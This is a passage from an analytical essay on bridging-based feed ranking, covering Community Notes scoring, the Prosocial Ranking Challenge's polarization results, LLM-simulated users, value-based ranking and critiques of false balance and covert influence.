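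The penalty also delays notes. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty has roughly the effect of adding nine ratings of zero to every note. If a note has k ratings, and they average r after subtracting what the other terms predict, its score is about r × k/(k + 9). X requires a score of at least 0.40, so a note with r = 0.6 needs 18 ratings to pass, and one with r = 0.5 needs 36. X also rejects notes with a slant of 0.5 or more in either direction.

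### From notes to posts

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested notes in surveys of its users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen only for winning at least 84% of the votes reduced agreement by 22%. Both parties also found the formula's notes more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. In separate trials on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

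In a later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. The researchers did not measure feelings toward the other party. Their results show that people on both sides can accept some of the same corrections, but not that a feed of widely approved posts would make them less hostile.

A feed would also need ratings much faster. According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm in 2025, publishes 6%. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed X's other main tests but not reached the 0.40 threshold. About a third would eventually reach it if they kept receiving similar ratings, but many stop getting rated. Laprevotte also cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes by coordinating.

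Likes are more plentiful than ratings, and X has tried combining the two. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that X used early likes to pick posts, then asked some Community Notes contributors what they thought of those posts. X wanted to develop an algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives. According to Social Media Today, X said the pilot ratings would not affect a post's reach, though it might later use such ratings to promote posts.

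*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that in 2021 Meta began to favour comments that drew positive engagement from a diverse set of users. Its internal experiments had found that this led to less polarizing content and fewer views of bullying comments. These results from a real platform are encouraging, but they don't measure how people felt about opponents afterwards.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

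The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did measure those feelings. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose better ranking algorithms. Expert judges chose three, and the team added two of its own. In March 2026, the team published results for 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer.

Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen items in a feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankers or the usual feed. Everyone's feed passed through the server with the same delay, so participants could not tell which group they were in from how slowly the page loaded.

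The study ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election, but by the final survey in January people had spent roughly three to four months with a changed feed. The two rankers that only reordered content began in September, and the other three began in October.

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD compared with the usual feed. The measure combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points, which the researchers estimate is equal to about two and a half years of change at the US trend.

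People became slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, by about the same amount. Neither change was clear on its own. The fall in polarization therefore partly reflects cooler feelings toward people's own party, not only less hostility toward opponents. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, so this result is not as close to their 2.1 points as it looks.

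The researchers found no clear change in empathy for the other side, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations) when asked, for example, whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively.

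### Did people use the platforms less?

In the main estimates, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are about 7%, 11% and 11% of average use on a computer. Total time across the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which could be due to chance.

These figures probably describe only the two rankers that reordered content. They are almost identical to the separate estimates for those two, even though the other three had different effects. One likely reason is that the statistical model compared people at the same date and the same stage of the experiment, and the control group's stages matched only those of the rankers that started first. A simple average of all five separate estimates gives smaller changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

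The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X differed. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that people found the new feeds a relief. Use fell on the other two platforms, so the results do not show that every company could adopt these rankings without losing activity.

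### Which rankers worked?

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added news | Up to 15% of posts from 95 reliable outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19 |
| Constructive, less toxic | Constructive posts and comments moved up, toxic ones moved down | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.48 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Surprising political posts replaced others | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.36 |
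| Constructive only | Constructive posts and comments moved up | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Diverse approval | Political posts expected to interest both parties replaced others | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51 |

Only the first two effects on polarization were distinguishable from zero. The ranker closest to bridging-based ranking had the smallest estimated effect, but the study was too small to show that any ranker worked better than another.

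The diverse approval version used the language model GPT-4o-mini to score political posts from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find them. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3, and the lower score determined its priority. No real Democrat or Republican had to approve of a post, and the researchers did not systematically check the model's scores against people's opinions. The weak result may mean that the model chose badly, that such posts do little to reduce dislike, or that the experiment missed a small effect. Time on X fell by about a sixth of average use, so this version could also be costly for a company.

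The two rankers that reordered posts instead relied on software that scored each item for qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and the use of a personal story. The researchers called these qualities "bridging", but a post could score well even if it didn't appeal to the other party. One ranker also subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering and similar qualities. Its effect was larger, which fits the earlier evidence that demoting hostility matters, but the difference between the two rankers could be due to chance.

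The added news came from outlets that two organisations rated as reliable. The system was designed to draw a quarter of it from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. It then favoured stories similar to posts the user had already seen, without checking that each person's selection remained balanced. The result resembles Levy's finding that subscriptions to opposing outlets slightly reduced dislike. But most of the news in the Challenge did not come from the other side, so familiar or moderate news may explain the result. The added news may also have displaced angrier posts.

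The stereotype-challenging ranker tested an idea close to surprising validators. Each time a feed loaded, it replaced the most political fifth of posts with others that alternated between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning. The researchers' examples of suitable content included a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for Black Americans and a report that Texas produced more solar energy than California. Some posts came from sources the user usually agreed with but argued for something the user opposed.

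This did not clearly reduce polarization, and people reported worse experiences. Their estimates of opponents' support for violence also rose, though that increase could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, or that the ranker may have removed political posts they valued. A surprising post can also be poorly argued, so the result doesn't rule out persuasion by a trusted person who has thought seriously about an issue.

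### How much weight can the result bear?

Polarization was one of ten primary outcomes that the researchers registered in advance, and they do not mention correcting for the number of outcomes. Based on the published figures, if the rankers had no effect, a change in polarization as large as the one they found would occur in about one in 40 experiments. To pass the strictest common correction for ten outcomes, a change that large would have to occur in only about one in 200.

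The result is supported by the fact that reducing polarization was the main purpose of four of the five rankers, and that all five estimates pointed in the same direction. But the estimates are not independent, because the researchers compared every ranker with the same control group. The thermometer result is weaker than the result on the combined measure, and its margin of error runs from a narrowing of about 3 points to no change.

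Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. People in the treatment and control groups were equally likely to answer a later survey, which is reassuring, but the rankers could still have driven away different kinds of people. For example, if angry people left the treatment groups and bored people left the control group, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

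The effect may also depend on whether people use X. Among people who had not used X on their computer before the experiment, the estimated fall in polarization was 0.015 SD, indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers removed only those who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate returned to 0.027 SD. The group without X users is smaller, so its estimate is less precise, and the difference between the two figures may not be real.

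The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. A platform that changed feeds on both phones and computers might have a larger effect. Stray and colleagues also expect calmer users to share calmer posts, and politicians and journalists to adapt their writing to what the feed rewards. These are plausible reasons to expect a larger effect, but the experiment did not test them. People who want attention could learn to imitate the qualities the software rewards, for example by adding an invented personal story to an attack.

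The researchers argue that even a small effect could be useful because a ranking can run indefinitely, whereas the larger effects of one-off treatments in the 2025 meta-analysis faded within weeks. In the Challenge, a small effect was present after months of use, but the results can't show whether it would last after the rankings stopped or keep growing if they continued.

### Simulated bridging feeds

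Stray and colleagues also cite a 2023 simulation by Petter Törnberg, Christopher Bail and others, in which language models played social media users. The researchers based the characters on an American election survey and gave them three feeds. One showed popular posts from accounts they followed, another popular posts from everyone, and the third favoured posts that people with opposing politics had liked. The third feed produced the most constructive and least toxic conversations between the parties.

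This supports the idea that a feed can bring opponents together without simply showing each side the other's most popular posts. But language models produced both the likes and the replies, so the results depend on how well the models imitate partisans. A simulated user can write a polite comment without feeling any warmer toward Republicans, and it can't lose interest and stop using the app. The weak result for diverse approval in real feeds is a reason not to rely on a language model to predict what both sides will value.

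Under the earlier formula for attraction and repulsion, a bridging feed would moderate opinions only if the posts that both sides approve of were close enough to readers' opinions to attract them. But people can approve of a post for its humour or style while rejecting its argument, so approval may be a poor guide to how close the post is to their opinions.

### Ranking by values instead of votes

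Another option is to let people choose what their feed promotes. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model labels the values each post expresses, and users decide how much to raise or lower posts expressing each of Schwartz's 19 values. Someone could promote posts about caring and demote posts about dominance, regardless of which party the posters support.

Two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, applied this to participants' own feeds on X. In the first, the researchers took people's priorities from a questionnaire. In the second, people adjusted the controls themselves and watched the feed change. Participants then saw a value-ranked feed beside the engagement-based one, without labels, and could generally identify which was which. This became harder when they combined more values, but the difficulty levelled off.

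The controls therefore have an effect that users can recognise, but these experiments do not show that value-ranked feeds reduce dislike between the parties or keep people on a platform. The feeds also do not necessarily bridge political differences. If liberals promote tolerance and conservatives promote tradition, the two groups could end up with less in common. Value ranking would resemble bridging only if people on both sides chose some of the same values, or if the platform promoted values that both shared.

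### Does broad approval create false balance?

Critics object that popularity with both sides is not evidence of truth or importance. Suppose an accurate report shows that a governor took bribes. If 90% of the governor's opponents and 20% of supporters approve of the report, the simplified formula gives it a broad-appeal score of 0.55. A joke about airline food that 70% of each side likes scores 0.70, so it ranks above the report. The governor's supporters can also lower the report's rank by refusing to approve of it.

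A platform can avoid part of this problem by comparing political posts only with other political posts. The diverse approval ranker did this, and was designed to keep politics at 15% or more of the posts it processed. Under these rules, jokes could not replace all the news, but a harmless story about a new bridge could still replace the bribery report.

Community Notes offers some reassurance that requiring the two sides to agree need not fill a platform with falsehoods they both like. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But that figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes failed because one side disliked them. The added-news ranker used outside ratings of reliability instead of votes, which protects unpopular facts but gives power to whoever rates the outlets.

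### Is it covert influence?

A company that ranks posts to reduce polarization is trying to change how citizens feel about political parties. Even people who support that aim might object if the company did it without telling them. In the Challenge, people chose to install the extension, and the screening survey said that researchers would make small changes to what they saw. Ordinary users of a platform would not have signed up for an experiment.

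Defenders reply that existing feeds also influence people. Kellogg Insight reports that in the Bluesky experiment, people with an engagement-based feed overestimated how much their own network disliked the other political side. A company that leaves such a ranking in place is therefore responsible for its political effects, but this doesn't justify any particular replacement.

Openness helps more. X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, which has made independent analysis possible, according to a submission to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's decisions about content. A platform could publish the goal and formula of a bridging feed in the same way, and let people turn it off. Several members of the Challenge team are building open-source feeds that Bluesky users will be able to choose. However, the people who choose a calmer feed may be the ones who need it least.

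*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* raises the related danger that companies or governments could use its method to force values on people. Giving users the controls reduces that danger, but someone still has to choose the default settings and which values the software can detect.

### Could it bury conflict that society needs?

Political movements often begin with demands that one side rejects. If a feed had ranked posts by broad approval during the American civil rights movement, segregationists' disapproval would have reduced the reach of posts demanding equal rights. A feed can therefore look peaceful because few users see posts from people with a serious complaint.

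Stray and colleagues answer that disagreement is a normal part of democracy and that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. Whether a ranker does this depends on its details. Their constructive, less toxic ranker subtracted up to 1/18 of a point for moral outrage but added up to 1/6 for a personal story, so an angry first-hand account of police abuse could still rise. But if the software also detected scapegoating and alienating language there, the combined penalty could cancel that gain.

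A different problem with systems based on votes is that they can reduce the influence of raters whose judgments are unpopular. In the original version of Community Notes, raters had to agree with the provisional result on at least 66% of the relevant notes for their ratings to count in the final calculation. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that people who mark a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if the system later classifies it as unhelpful. These penalties help remove careless or malicious raters, but they can also fall on someone who is right before most others are.

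The formula also protects a group only if it can detect that the group disagrees. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still places everyone on a single axis, although it expects to add more. Suppose 10% of each party belongs to an ethnic minority, and a post insults that minority. If 5% of the minority and 65% of everyone else approve of the post, approval is 59% in both parties. A formula that detects only the party divide would treat the post as common ground. Counting the minority separately would reveal its disapproval, but the platform would then have to decide which groups to count separately.
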